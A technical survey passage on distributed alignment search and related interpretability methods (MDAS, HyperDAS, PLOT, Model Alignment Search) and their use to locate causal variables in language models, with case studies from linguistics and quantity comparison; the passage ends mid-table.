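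The result on 1,000 inputs that Alpaca answers wrongly is harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues note that the IIA of 0.71 is far above the task accuracy of zero, and suggest that Alpaca uses the same mechanism on these inputs and narrowly misses the right answer. But zero is the wrong baseline in a task with two answers. If the correct answer to the base is "yes" and Alpaca says "no", a swap that should change the answer to "no" counts as a success even when it has no effect. A random rotation tested on the same inputs would be a fairer baseline. The correlation of 0.84 is better evidence for a shared mechanism, since it means largely the same sites score well.

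The transfer tests also help rule out alignments that arise by chance. On a LLaMA with random weights, the search reached an IIA of 0.69 at some tokens, but this fell to zero in every transfer test.

The Boundless DAS experiments on Alpaca don't test whether the swapped states resemble any that Alpaca produces on ordinary inputs. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, used the same set-up and found that the swapped states were further from the natural states than natural states are from each other. This difference is harmless if later layers ignore it, but it could activate pathways that no ordinary input uses, and the network might then give the counterfactual label for the wrong reason. Grant and colleagues added a loss term that pulls swapped states towards natural ones, which reduced the difference without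 lowering accuracy.

### What a failed search can mean

Alpaca may still represent the mid-point and the bracket despite their low scores. Both depend only on the two bounds, which come before the amount in the prompt, but the search began at the amount's first digit. Alpaca could store the mid-point at a token in the instruction and read it from there when needed, and the search would have missed it unless that token was the control token.

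The search could have missed a variable in other ways. The researchers skipped 25 of the 32 layers, and even the best of their three training runs may have ended at a poor rotation. If Alpaca spreads a variable over several tokens, a swap at one token's position may leave enough of the old value at the others to preserve the answer. Rotating ten tokens together would require a matrix of about 1.7 billion entries, which was too large for their hardware. The next section covers methods that also learn where to intervene.

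Wu and colleagues mention two further limits. A rotation finds only linear subspaces, so it might miss a variable that the network represents in a highly non-linear way, and the search can test only algorithms that somebody has thought of. Stanford NLP's *Scaling interpretability with LLMs* (2023), the project's web page, therefore says that IIA can rank proposed alignments but that nothing conclusive can be inferred from a failed one.

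Finding a subspace for one algorithm also doesn't rule out the others. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) used Boundless DAS to test three possible mechanisms behind language models' use of pronouns, and found a subspace for each at some layer of every network. In Llama-3.1-8B, the best scores were 0.78 for a mechanism based on group binding and 0.74 for one based on stereotypes, both at layer 8, which gives little reason to prefer either.

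### How task accuracy limits the score

All four price-tagging algorithms always give the correct answer, but Alpaca gives it 85% of the time, so IIA on pairs of identical prompts is 0.85. On other pairs, Alpaca's errors in handling the base prompt often remain after the swap. Even the right algorithm, aligned with the right subspace, would therefore usually have an IIA below 1.00.

IIA can exceed task accuracy, as the left boundary's 0.90 shows, because a swap can replace a comparison that Alpaca got wrong with one that it got right. An algorithm that reproduces the network's mistakes could reach an IIA of 100% on an inaccurate network. If Alpaca ignored the cents, an algorithm that compared only whole dollars would predict both its right and wrong answers.

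Restricting the evaluation to inputs that Alpaca gets right raised IIA only from 0.86 to 0.88. If Alpaca's errors were the only thing lowering IIA, the score on these inputs should be close to 1.00. Some of the remaining failures may come from swaps that combine two prompts Alpaca handles correctly into a case it would get wrong. The rest must come from the alignment or the algorithm, so "both boundaries" is a good approximation to what Alpaca does on this task, but probably not a full description.

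*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) addresses partial IIA scores by using several algorithms to explain one network. It scores every pair of inputs under each algorithm as 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on how many of the two swap directions match. It then divides the inputs among the algorithms so that each keeps a minimum IIA on its own share. The division doesn't show why the network would switch algorithms, but it identifies the inputs on which a given explanation holds.

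Swaps can also help predict errors. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) start from prompts that a network answers correctly and copy in the subspace's values from a new prompt. If the swaps reliably reproduce the network's answer to the new prompt, the method predicts that the answer is correct. One of their five tasks is a version of price tagging with the two-boundary algorithm, and one of its harder variants replaces the dollar sign with the lira sign. Across the tasks, the method improved on earlier ones by an average of 13.84% in AUC-ROC on inputs unlike those used for fitting. AUC-ROC measures how well a score ranks correct answers above wrong ones.

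## Searching over attributes, sites and pairs of networks

Boundless DAS learns the size of a subspace but leaves the other choices to the researcher. Later methods learn some of those choices. They separate several attributes stored in the same hidden state, find the token or layer to edit, or align the same variable across two networks.

### Changing one attribute and leaving the others

A language model's hidden state for "Paris" can hold the city's country, language and continent. If DAS trains only on swaps that should change the continent, it may return a subspace that carries most of what the network stores about the city. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark that tests for this.

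Suppose the base mentions Paris and the source is the sentence "Tokyo is a large city". The swap replaces the part of the base's state that supposedly holds the continent with the same part of the source's state. The model should now complete "Paris is in the continent of" with "Asia", but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". Many of the source sentences come from Wikipedia and don't prompt the model for any attribute.

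RAVEL covers five types of entity: 3,552 cities, 928 Nobel laureates, 986 verbs, 563 physical objects and 799 occupations. Each type has four to six attributes. For cities these are country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude. The benchmark keeps only prompts that the network under study answers correctly, and its test sets contain either new entities or new prompt wordings.

Each attribute A gets three scores:

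- Cause: the share of swaps after which a prompt about A gives the source entity's value.
- Iso: the share of swaps after which a prompt about another attribute still gives the base entity's value, averaged over the other attributes.
- Disentangle: the average of Cause and Iso.

A swap that does nothing has a Cause score near 0% and an Iso score of 100%, so its Disentangle score is about 50%.

Multi-task DAS (MDAS), which Huang and colleagues introduced with the benchmark, trains on both requirements. With k attributes, the loss for the subspace of attribute A is

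L(A) = L_cause(A) + (1/(k − 1)) × Σ over the other attributes B of L_iso(B)

L_cause and L_iso are both cross-entropy losses computed after the swap. The label is the source's value of A in L_cause and the base's value of B in L_iso. When A is the continent of a city, L_iso averages over five other attributes, so a subspace that also encodes the city's language raises the loss.

The next table gives Disentangle scores for Llama2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns, without labels, to represent a hidden state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The learned mask uses gradient descent to pick individual neurons to swap.

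| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state swapped | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Learned mask over neurons | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| MDAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

MDAS scores best, but on new entities it scores only ten points higher than a swap that does nothing. All the figures are also slightly inflated, because Huang and colleagues report each method's best test score across Llama2-7B's 32 layers.

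Some attributes were hard to separate. Swapping the continent subspace that DAS found also changed the time zone 62% of the time. MDAS mostly removed such side effects, but it couldn't separate country from language, or latitude from longitude. All five methods that train on labelled data had difficulty with the same pairs, which suggests that the cause lies in Llama2-7B and not in any one method.

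RAVEL's labels may also be too strict. A country determines its continent, but a perfect score for "country" requires the network to place Paris in both Japan and Europe after the swap. If Llama2-7B works out the continent from the country, a correct swap of the country should change both, and RAVEL would count that as a failure.

Larger subspaces generally had higher Cause scores and lower Iso scores. MDAS reached high scores with about 4% of the state's dimensions. The country subspace had a fairly high Cause score from layer 8 on, but its Iso score rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, where the Disentangle score peaked.

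### Learning which tokens to edit

The RAVEL experiments swap states only at the last token of the entity's name. Huang and colleagues chose this site because earlier work suggested that information about an entity collects there. They expected better methods to consider other tokens.

*HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains a second network, called a hypernetwork, to choose the tokens. The hypernetwork is an eight-layer transformer that reads a description of the attribute in plain English. For example, the description might be "the country of a city", with "Vienna is in" as the base and "I love Paris" as the source.

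1. The hypernetwork reads the description while attending to the language model's hidden states on both prompts, and condenses everything into one vector, e.
2. Using e, it gives every pairing of a base token with a source token a weight between 0 and 1. Each base token also has a weight for being left alone, and its weights add up to 1. Here the largest weight goes to the pair "nna" (the last token of "Vienna") and "Paris".
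3. From e it also computes a vector v, which determines the subspace to swap.
4. At each base token, the method mixes the source states according to the weights and swaps the mixture into the subspace. The language model then completes the base prompt with "France".

Training uses cross-entropy on RAVEL's labels and changes only the hypernetwork and the starting subspace.

In step 3, HyperDAS takes one starting subspace of 128 dimensions (out of 4,096) and reflects it with the matrix

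H = I − 2vvᵀ/(vᵀv)

This Householder transformation mirrors the space across the plane perpendicular to v. In two dimensions, v = (1, −1) exchanges the two coordinates, so the direction (0.6, 0.8) becomes (0.8, 0.6). The transformation preserves lengths and right angles, so the new set of directions is still valid for a DAS swap.

However, a reflection leaves every direction perpendicular to v unchanged, so it changes at most one of the subspace's 128 dimensions. The subspaces for any two attributes in one trained HyperDAS therefore differ in at most two dimensions. Sun and colleagues found that the vectors v cluster by attribute and conclude that HyperDAS learns a different subspace for each, but their formula allows only this small difference.

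The vector v also depends on the two prompts, so the subspace can change from one pair to the next. DAS has to find one subspace that works for all pairs, which is a stricter test of whether the network stores the attribute in a fixed place.

The next table compares the two methods on Llama3-8B, with one HyperDAS per entity type. Each cell gives Cause and then Iso.

| Entity type | MDAS | HyperDAS |
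|---|---|---|
| City | 55.8 / 77.9 | 70.8 / 93.9 |
| Nobel laureate | 56.0 / 93.5 | 55.4 / 95.1 |
| Occupation | 50.7 / 88.1 | 50.4 / 99.1 |
| Physical object | 85.0 / 97.9 | 92.7 / 97.2 |
| Verb | 74.3 / 79.6 | 93.0 / 98.9 |

The average Disentangle score is 84.7 for HyperDAS and 76.0 for MDAS. Cities and verbs account for most of the gain. For Nobel laureates and occupations, HyperDAS is no better than MDAS at changing the target attribute. A single HyperDAS for all five types scores 80.7.

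### Keeping the second network honest

A powerful hypernetwork could raise the score without finding anything in the language model. Sun and colleagues discuss this risk and describe two shortcuts that appeared in training.

One shortcut the hypernetwork learned was to skip the swap whenever the base prompt and the description specified different attributes. If the base prompt asks for Vienna's country and the description specifies its latitude, the right answer after the swap is still "Austria", so skipping the swap gives a perfect Iso score whatever the subspace contains. Sun and colleagues therefore hide the base prompt from the hypernetwork, starting at the first word that reveals the attribute.

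The hypernetwork can also spread the swap over many tokens. With weights between 0 and 1, it can copy one source token into most of the base, or blend many source states into something close to an arbitrary edit. An extra loss term penalises any source token whose weights add up to more than 1 across the base. At test time the method keeps only the pairs with the highest weight in both their row and column and sets their weights to 1, so each base token gets at most one source token.

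The penalty needs careful tuning. With no penalty or too large a penalty, HyperDAS scored about 94% with blended swaps but did badly when the weights had to be 0 or 1. Sun and colleagues phase in the penalty during the second half of training.

They also trained a symmetric version, because they reasoned that a network should read an attribute from the same place where an edit can change it. This version scored 83.9 on cities, slightly above the standard version's 82.4, but 62.6 on verbs, where the standard version scored 96.0. A single symmetric model for all entity types scored 54.8, close to the score for making no edit.

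The standard version selects sites differently in the source and base prompts. For three-token city names, it read from the last token of the name in at least 95% of source prompts but mostly wrote to the second-last token in base prompts. At layer 29, it often wrote to punctuation in prompts formatted as code. Intervening at these sites may be an effective way to change the output, but that is weak evidence that the network stores the attribute there.

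An ablation on cities partly addresses the worry that the hypernetwork tailors the subspace to each pair. Sun and colleagues removed the hypernetwork's attention to the language model's hidden states, so the subspace could depend only on the description. The score fell from 82.4 to 76.1, still well above the 66.9 of MDAS. The version that swapped whole states instead of a subspace scored 49.1, with a Cause score of 0.8, so it had learned to leave the output unchanged.

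HyperDAS needs about 2.4 times as much computation as MDAS for one pass through the data for one attribute. Sun and colleagues claim that HyperDAS has an advantage in memory, since it adds 52 GB to the language model's 16 GB however many attributes it covers, while MDAS adds 4.1 GB for each. For all 23 attributes in RAVEL, the total is 68 GB for HyperDAS and 110.3 GB for MDAS. But MDAS needs that much only if all 23 subspaces are in memory together, and training them one after another would need about 20 GB.

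HyperDAS still works within a single layer. The researchers found the best one, around layer 15, by training at every second layer.

### Narrowing the search over layers

In *PLOT*, Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) search for the layer before training any rotation. They swap each variable in the algorithm and each candidate site in the network, then match variables to sites whose swaps change the output in similar ways.

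We can use the algorithm for "p and q" again, with three pairs of base and source: (F, T) with (T, T), (T, F) with (T, T), and (T, T) with (F, T). Swapping V1 changes the output from F to T in the first pair, leaves it unchanged in the second and changes it from T to F in the third. If we count a change towards T as 1 and a change towards F as −1, V1 has the effect signature (1, 0, −1). Suppose a network has two candidate sites, A and B, and we measure how much swapping each one changes the network's probability of answering T.

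| Swap | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 in the algorithm | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| V2 in the algorithm | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Site A in the network | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.8 |
| Site B in the network | 0.0 | 0.7 | −0.1 |

Site A's signature has a squared distance of 0.06 from V1's and 2.26 from V2's. Site B's signature is 2.30 from V1's and 0.10 from V2's.

PLOT matches variables to sites using optimal transport, a method for finding the best way to move mass from one distribution to another. Each variable starts with an equal share of the mass, and each site must receive an equal share. The method minimises the total, over all moves, of the mass moved times the squared distance between the variable's signature and the site's. In the example, sending V1's half to A and V2's half to B gives 0.5 × 0.06 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.08, while the opposite assignment gives 2.28. The solution is a table of how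 much mass goes from each variable to each site, and it can split a variable's mass over several sites. PLOT also adds a term that favours spread-out solutions, which makes the problem quick to solve.

Requiring every site to receive an equal share of mass causes problems when most sites are irrelevant. With two variables and 26 layers, each variable has to send mass to many layers unrelated to it. Chang and colleagues therefore relax this requirement for large searches, so that every variable still sends all its mass but a site may receive little or none.

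The rest of the procedure turns the table into an edit.

1. For each variable, keep the K sites that received the most mass and rescale their shares to weights that add up to 1.
2. At each of these sites, add the difference between source and base to the base state, multiplied by the site's weight and by an overall strength λ.
3. Choose K and λ by IIA on a second set of pairs, then measure IIA on a third.

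If λ times a site's weight is 1, the edit is an ordinary swap at that site. Above 1, it overshoots the source's value. In the largest experiment, the search allowed λ = 30 with at most five sites. At that setting, the edit would add at least six times the difference between the source and base values to at least one site, so these edits can move further from natural states than DAS swaps do.

PLOT can run in stages. It first matches variables to whole layers and keeps the best layer, then matches them to blocks of neurons or to principal components (the directions along which the layer's states vary most) within that layer. DAS can also follow the first stage, training rotations only at the chosen layer.

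### How much PLOT saves

On hierarchical equality, the task of comparing two pairs of objects, PLOT reached an average IIA of 0.993 in 3.9 seconds, and DAS reached 0.997 in 184 seconds. The search covered the 48 individual neurons of a three-layer network, with no rotation. In one run, PLOT swapped six neurons for one relation and five for the other.

The best localist alignment that Geiger and colleagues found for this task scored 0.73. PLOT's network used a different encoding of the objects, and its edits changed one relation at a time, so the two results aren't directly comparable. But they suggest that the weak localist scores came partly from the search.

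PLOT had less time to save on binary addition. A small recurrent network read two 4-bit numbers one position at a time, and the variables were its three internal carries. PLOT's edits along principal components reached 0.936. PLOT followed by DAS matched a full DAS search at 0.991 and took 15.2 seconds instead of 54.7.

The largest test used Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer language model, on multiple-choice questions such as "The sky is blue. What color is the sky?" with four lettered colours to choose from. The algorithm first finds the position of the right colour and then looks up its letter. All the edits were at the last token of the prompt.

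| Method | IIA, position | IIA, letter | Average | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned mask over principal components | 0.770 | 0.944 | 0.857 | 15 |
| PLOT in two stages, principal components | 0.764 | 0.958 | 0.861 | 68 |
| PLOT, then DAS at the chosen layers | 0.881 | 0.869 | 0.875 | 25 |
| DAS at every layer | 0.922 | 0.870 | 0.896 | 510 |

PLOT-guided DAS saves time almost entirely by training fewer rotations. The full search trains 520, one for each combination of 2 variables, 26 layers and 10 subspace sizes, while the guided search trains 20. The guided search scores about four points lower on the position variable. PLOT without DAS is harder to recommend here, because the learned mask is as accurate and more than four times as fast.

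The position is also the more informative of the two variables. Swapping Gemma's whole state at layer 24 gave the right letter in about 97% of calibration pairs, better than any method in the table. The test on Gemma uses only pairs in which the variable changes, so copying too much doesn't lower an edit's score.

Optimal transport may matter less than the staged search. Chang and colleagues tried simpler matching methods in its place for two-stage edits on blocks of neurons. Transport with the default signature scored 0.833 in 49 minutes, while scoring each site directly by IIA reached 0.853 in 24 minutes. A signature based on Kullback–Leibler divergence raised transport to 0.862, but the same signature scored 0.0085 in a one-stage search, so the result can depend heavily on how the researcher measures an effect.

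The relaxed form of transport led to better layer choices for the position variable than the strict form. The strict form selected layer 6 in all five runs, and whole-state swaps there had an IIA of zero. The relaxed form selected layer 17 or 19, with an IIA between 0.685 and 0.775.

### Moving a variable between two networks

All the methods so far compare a network with an algorithm. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) compares two networks by copying a subspace from one into the other.

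Each network gets its own map Q, a rotation multiplied by a single number that adjusts the scale. The maps should put the variable into the same coordinates for both networks. In the small network for "p and q", p lies along the tilted direction (0.94, 0.34). If another network kept p in its second neuron, its map would turn the state by a quarter circle, and p would be the first coordinate in both. To move the variable from network A into network B, the method computes

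h_new = Q_B⁻¹( (1 − D) Q_B h_B + D Q_A h_A )

where D keeps the variable's coordinates and sets the rest to zero. This is the DAS swap with the source state taken from a different network.

For two networks, the loss averages over four kinds of swap: from A to B, from B to A, within A and within B. Swaps within a network encourage the map to separate the coordinates that affect behaviour from those that don't. Grant reports the IIA of the worst direction, so a high score means the variable can be transferred both ways.

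An older method, model stitching, learns a map from A's hidden states to B's. Each ordered pair of networks needs its own map, so comparing five networks takes 20 maps, while Model Alignment Search takes five. A stitched map can also rely on parts of A's state that A doesn't use, and it replaces B's state entirely. In Grant's tests, stitching was nearly perfect even with two-dimensional maps, whereas DAS and Model Alignment Search needed at least four dimensions.

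Most of the experiments used small networks that read a series of items and then had to produce the same number of responses. If A has counted three items and B five, copying the count from A to B should make B respond three times. Grant trained both two-layer transformers and gated recurrent units (GRUs), which carry a single state from token to token, on this task.

Pairs of GRUs aligned well. The hidden states of GRUs and transformers did not align, although two standard similarity measures, which compare the pattern of distances or correlations between states, gave fairly high values. Alignment probably failed because the transformer recounts the items at every step, so editing one of its hidden states doesn't change its later count.

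GRUs were trained on different counting tasks, including rounding the count to the nearest multiple of three and finding its remainder after division by four. DAS found a count variable in each network, but Model Alignment Search was less successful at moving it between networks than DAS was at moving it within one. Two networks can therefore both pass a DAS test for the same variable and still encode it differently.

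Grant also fine-tuned copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on toxic or nontoxic text. Pairs of toxic models had a higher IIA than mixed pairs, but pairs of nontoxic models did not. Grant suggests that comparing a new model with known ones could help diagnose toxicity. But IIA here measures how well one model predicts text the other generated, so the difference could also arise if toxic text were more repetitive.

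One variant is for networks that researchers can record but not edit, such as brains. It adds a loss that pulls the edited state towards a recorded state with the same variable values. In a simulation that treated one GRU as if it could not be edited, the variant worked better than stitching. Checking the map on a real brain would still require stimulating the brain.

### What each method learns

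None of these methods learns the layer, the tokens and the subspace in a single run. The compute figures below come from different networks and hardware, so they are comparable only within a row.

| Method | What it learns | What the researcher still supplies | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDAS | A subspace for one attribute that leaves the others unchanged | Layer, token, subspace size, values of all attributes | 4.1 GB of memory per attribute |
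| HyperDAS | Tokens and a subspace, from a description | Layer, subspace size, values of all attributes | About 2.4 times the computation of MDAS |
| PLOT, then DAS | A layer, then a subspace within it | Algorithm, token, list of candidate sites, measure of effect | 25 minutes, against 510 for DAS at every layer |
| Model Alignment Search | One map per network | Layer, subspace size, matching inputs for the networks | n maps for n networks, against n(n − 1) for stitching |

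## Where variables have been located in language models

DAS and its variants return a site, a subspace and a score. Researchers often sum up such a result by saying that they have located a variable, which can mean three different things:

- Sufficiency: changing the state at this site is enough to change the output as the algorithm predicts.
- Compactness: changing a few dimensions of that state is enough.
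- Exclusivity: no other site carries the variable.

A high score on new pairs of inputs is evidence that a subspace is sufficient. Testing whether it is also compact requires comparing subspaces of different sizes, since one run with 256 dimensions can't show whether 10 would have done as well.

It is harder to show that a subspace holds the only influential copy of a variable in its layer. For example, the prompts "The man near the cabinet" and "The men near the cabinet" differ only in number. If swapping one subspace between them always changes the verb, in both directions, then the model continues the plural prompt with "is" when it receives the singular value, even though the rest of that layer still comes from the plural run. A perfect score in both directions therefore rules out a second influential copy in the same layer, but a score of 90% does not.

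In a transformer, a variable usually has sites in several layers, at the word that introduces it in earlier layers and at the word where the model uses it in later ones. A site is therefore rarely the variable's only one in the whole network, even if it is the only one in its layer.

### DAS compared with other methods

Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) built the benchmark *CausalGym* from pairs of short sentences that differ in one grammatical feature, like the two prompts above. Each method proposes one direction in the hidden state at a given layer and token. The experimenter swaps the value along that direction and measures how far the next-word probabilities move. For the prompts above, with the singular sentence as the base, the score is

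odds = ln( p_base(is)/p_base(are) × p_swap(are)/p_swap(is) )

where p_base is the model's probability before the swap and p_swap its probability afterwards. Suppose the model gives "is" a probability of 0.40 and "are" 0.01, and the swap changes these to 0.03 and 0.30. The score is ln(40 × 10), or about 6. A swap that changes nothing scores 0.

This score has no upper limit, and it can be high even when the model's answer stays the same. If "are" rose from 0.0001 to 0.01 while "is" fell from 0.40 to 0.30, the score would be 4.9, but the model would still prefer "is". An odds score therefore can't be converted into an IIA.

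*CausalGym* also includes a control task, which keeps the sentences but labels them with arbitrary next words. DAS trains on the model's output, so it might find a direction that produces an arbitrary word even if the model never uses that direction for grammar. Subtracting the control score leaves the effect specific to the grammatical feature.

On Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, DAS had larger effects than the other methods, including linear probes and principal components. Some advantage is unsurprising, because DAS optimises a quantity close to the one the benchmark measures, while linear probes and principal components do not use the model's output.

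*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), has a track that compares methods for locating causal variables in language models. DAS again performed best. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons, perhaps because an autoencoder learns features without information about the variable the researcher is looking for.

The advantage can be small, as it was on RAVEL and in the PLOT study's test on Gemma-2-2B.

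Both benchmarks mainly test sufficiency. *CausalGym* makes the comparison fair by limiting every method to a single direction, but it doesn't test whether a second direction would have added to the effect.

### Missing objects and syntactic islands

Several case studies apply the *CausalGym* approach to questions from linguistics. In "I know what she saw", the object of "saw" is missing because "what" stands for it. Linguists call "what" the filler and the empty place the gap. "I know that she saw" still needs an object. A model that tracks this difference should predict a full stop after the first and a word such as "it" or "the" after the second.

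In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler–Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) trained interventions on one kind of filler-gap sentence and applied them to others, such as questions and relative clauses. The effects transferred, which suggests that language models process these constructions in similar ways. Directions learned on frequent constructions transferred better, and directions learned on other constructions had more effect on rare ones.

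Boguraev and Mahowald (2026), in *Causal Drawbridges*, studied cases where English speakers find such a gap unnatural. "I know what she hates art and loves" sounds wrong, but "I know what she looked down and saw" is fine, although both have a gap in the second of two verb phrases joined by "and". Linguists call a phrase that blocks a gap an island. People's judgements of these sentences fall along a scale, and so did the predictions of 25 language models, whose correlations with human ratings ranged from 0.54 to 0.80.

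The researchers ran DAS on three of these models (gpt2, pythia-410m-deduped and Qwen2-0.5b) with one-dimensional subspaces. For every layer and word position, they trained separate interventions on the outputs of the whole layer, its attention heads and its MLP block. Each intervention had a control trained on the same sentences with the labels flipped.

In one experiment, researchers trained DAS only on simple sentences such as "I saw what she got" and then applied the learned directions to 33 sentence types with joined verb phrases. The directions had a larger effect on sentence types where a model more strongly predicted a gap. The models seem to use their ordinary filler-gap mechanism in these sentences, with the island weakening its effect.

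Another experiment looked for what causes the weakening. The base was always a sentence with an unacceptable gap, such as "I know what she baked cookies and won", and the source was a sentence with an acceptable one. Each run trained on six sentence types of each kind and tested on two. In gpt2, the output of layer 6 at "and" had an odds score 5.03 above its control. If the score uses the natural logarithm, as in *CausalGym*, the swap multiplied the odds of a gap by a factor about 150 times as large as the control's.

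Sentence types not used in training also fell along the learned direction in roughly the order of the model's own predictions. This is better evidence than the odds score, because training used only the two ends of the scale. But the direction may encode something simpler than a blocking mechanism, such as what kind of verb phrase came first. A classifier given only the average of standard word vectors for the first verb phrase separated the 16 training types with 100% accuracy in leave-one-out tests, and the first verb alone gave 75%. Boguraev and Mahowald acknowledge that they can't rule out surface features such as whether the verb takes an object.

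They also searched for examples by running gpt2 on 100,000 eight-token pieces of text from Project Gutenberg books and sorting them by their value along the direction above "and". Phrases such as "look up and see", where "and" joins the steps of one event, were at the acceptable end, and lists such as "meat and bread" were at the other. They propose that "and" has two senses, and that people may distinguish them too. This hypothesis came from reading examples, so it still needs testing with people.

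These swaps all test sufficiency, and only from unacceptable to acceptable. The study fixed the subspace at one dimension, so it doesn't test compactness. The sweep over positions is evidence against exclusivity in gpt2, which showed strong effects from the first verb phrase through the second verb. In the other two models, the effect was weak until the last position.

### One direction for several languages

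If DAS finds a direction for grammatical number in English, swapping activations along the same direction might change the number of an Italian verb. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) tests this with fifteen languages and three constructions: agreement between subject and verb, agreement between a name and a later pronoun, and filler-gap sentences. Not every language has every construction (Chinese verbs don't mark number, for example), but seven languages appear in all three.

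The researchers studied mGPT (1.3 billion parameters), tiny-aya-base (3.4 billion), and the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2. For each language, layer and word position, they trained a one-dimensional intervention for 100 steps and tested it on 100 new sentence pairs. They then applied each learned direction to the other languages.

A direction might produce a large effect just by disturbing the model, so the study used several controls. One kept the sentences but replaced "is" and "are" with unrelated words such as "dog" and "run". Another applied the direction to a different construction, where a direction for verb number should have no effect. Transfer between languages was significantly stronger than in these two controls. The directions mostly still worked in a third control, which used new grammatical continuations, so they don't depend only on the particular words in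 the training sentences.

These controls support the claim that the direction carries something like grammatical number itself. Its success in other languages is further evidence, because the words differ. The direction could still be linking translated words, but the researchers argue against this because, at all nine positions tested, transfer was weaker between languages with more different syntax. Language family predicted transfer less consistently. For number agreement, for example, transfer was clearly stronger within a family at the phrase between the subject and the verb, but less reliably so elsewhere.

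Languages grammatically close to many others tended to send and receive more transfer. In mGPT, the only model in the study with open training data, this closeness correlated with transfer at 0.59 to 0.85, depending on the construction. The correlation between transfer and the amount of training text was 0.72 for pronouns but only 0.20 and 0.23 for the other two constructions. Each correlation was computed from 7 to 13 languages, and Boguraev and colleagues call the correlations suggestive.

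In the sweep, the variable appears at different sites at different depths. The effect is strongest at the first words that carry the information in early layers, at the words that follow in middle layers, and at the last word before the prediction in late layers. Each site is enough to shift the output at its own depth, but none is the variable's only location in the network. As in the islands study, the use of one dimension was an experimental choice, so the result does not show that the variable is one-dimensional.

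DAS also can't find distinctions that are missing from its training pairs. Arabic has a dual form for exactly two things, as well as a singular and a plural. A direction trained on English number might transfer badly to Arabic for that reason, but the poor score would not show that Arabic has a dual.

### Comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m

In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) studied prompts such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" One way to answer is to convert both lengths to metres and compare 1.1 with 1.2. Another is to compare the numbers and the units separately, then add the differences. In base-10 logarithms, 110 is larger than 1.2 by log(110/1.2) = 1.96, and a centimetre is smaller than a metre by 2. The sum is −0.04, so 1.2 m is larger.

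The sum is the margin of the comparison. Seven models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, did well when the margin was far from zero and badly when it was near zero, as it is here. Errors by Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, clustered where the number and the unit favoured opposite answers and nearly cancelled out.

The researchers then used linear models with different features to predict how strongly Qwen3-4B-Base preferred one answer over the other. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the preference that each set of features explains, on new comparisons of metric lengths. In the last column, the margin is at most 0.2 in either direction.

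| Features | All comparisons | Close comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Exact margin | 0.690 | 0.022 |
| Both lengths on a common scale | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| Exact number and unit differences | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| Only which number and which unit is larger | 0.817 | 0.763 |

In close comparisons, Qwen3's preference depends mainly on which number and which unit is larger, and very little on how much larger they are. Sasaki and colleagues call these cues heuristics because they often lead to the right answer but don't guarantee it.

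DAS then tested which variables the hidden states contain. In the main hypothesis, the variables are the number difference and the unit difference, while in the main alternative they are the two lengths on a common scale. Both algorithms give the right answer to every ordinary prompt, but swaps with two sources, such as "50 cm or 2 m" and "3 m or 4 m", distinguish them.

- Under the main hypothesis, the number difference comes from the first source and the unit difference from the second. The left number is 25 times the right, and the units are equal, so the answer is the left length.
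- Under the alternative, the left length comes from the first source and the right length from the second. Half a metre is shorter than 4 metres, so the answer is the right length.

The base prompt supplies only the wording of the two possible answers. The researchers trained on 20,000 such combinations and tested on 1,000 others. Half the swaps should change the output, so swaps that never changed it would score 0.5.

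IIA was between 0.876 and 0.955 at layers 8, 12, 16 and 20 of Qwen3-4B-Base, measured at the last token of the second unit with 512 dimensions for each difference. Three other hypotheses scored above chance but lower at every layer reported. The first used the two converted lengths as variables, the second used all four numbers and units separately, and the third used the number difference and the two units. The ranking was the same for three random seeds and held broadly across the other models and unit systems.

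The swaps support the claim that number and unit differences describe the variables better, but they do not test whether the model combines these differences by heuristic. The high-level model in the DAS experiment adds the two exact differences and checks whether the sum is above zero, which always gives the right answer. The evidence for heuristics comes from the linear models, where the exact differences explain almost nothing in close comparisons. A high-level model whose only variables were the signs of the differences would have tested the heuristic directly.

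Of the three meanings of "located", the study's evidence is strongest for sufficiency. The study also tested every token and layer in Qwen3-4B-Base and found the strongest effects around the last token of the second unit. This result is relevant to exclusivity but can't settle it with an IIA of about 0.9. The two differences together occupy 1,024 of the 2,560 dimensions in Qwen3-4B's hidden states, or 40%. The hypotheses ranked the same when the total was 256, 512 or 2,048, but the study doesn't claim that a small subspace is enough.

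The results apply to models that answer immediately. A version of Qwen3-4B trained to reason in text before answering often wrote out the conversion to a common unit, which may spread the relevant information over many generated tokens.

### Whether an answer is correct

*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claim of compactness. It examines whether hidden states distinguish correct from incorrect answers, mostly using TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, each with right and wrong answers. The researchers ran DAS on five models with subspaces of 1 to 32 dimensions and concluded that the causal effect fits in at most five dimensions. The scores below are AUC, where 0.5 is chance.

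| Model | 1 dimension | 3 dimensions | 5 dimensions | 32 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.751 | 0.741 | 0.762 | 0.735 |
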